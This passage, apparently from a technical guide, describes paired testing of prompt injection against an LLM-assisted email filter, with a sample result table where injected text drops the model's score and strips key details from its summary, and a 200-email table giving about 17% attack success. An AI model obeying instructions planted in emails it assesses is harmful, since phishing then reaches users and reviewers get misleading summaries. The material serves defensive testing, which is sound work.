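3. Keep the sender, links, attachments and all other text the same. Send the versions to a test mailbox in random order, so that a change in the sender's reputation doesn't affect only one version.
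4. Repeat each version several times. Stalwart's default settings allow some variation in the model's answers. Rspamd can store an answer for an hour, so ten quick repetitions might return one answer ten times unless the tester turns this off.
5. Record m, f, R, the verdict, the summary, the response time and any missing answer.

The injected versions should cover instructions, ready-made assessments, false context, padding and text that disrupts the analysis. The company should keep them in a restricted folder that its AI assistants can't read.

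This could be the result for one pair:

| Result | Original | With injected text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's score (m) | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Floor (f) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Final score (R) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Verdict | Quarantine | Quarantine |
| Summary | Gives the sender's domain and the link's destination | Leaves out both |

The model's score shows that the injected text had an effect, though the verdict alone would suggest it had none. The floor also doesn't correct the summary. If an assistant can read emails awaiting review, the software should display a fixed warning instead of a generated summary for any email with f at or above the review threshold.

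For each summary, the tester records whether the sender's domain, the link's destination, the attachment type and the amount are correct, changed or missing.

Suppose a test of 200 phishing emails gives these verdicts:

| | Injected version caught | Injected version missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original caught | 150 | 30 |
| Original missed | 6 | 14 |

The filter caught 180 of the originals, and the injected text got 30 of those through, so the attack success rate is about 17%. In 6 other cases, the filter missed the original but caught the version with injected text. Hasan and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen when the injected text itself looks suspicious. If the text had no real effect, a split as uneven as 30 to 6 would occur less than once in 10,000 tests.

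ActiveCampaign, the marketing platform that sent the tag-character emails, ran its own paired test and told Microsoft that messages with the invisible characters received the same moderation verdicts as versions without them. The company did not say how many messages it tested, and the scores could have differed even though the verdicts matched.

The test can also reveal a flaw in the floor. If f is 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for the injected version every time the tester runs the pair, one of the supposedly independent checks depends on the message text.
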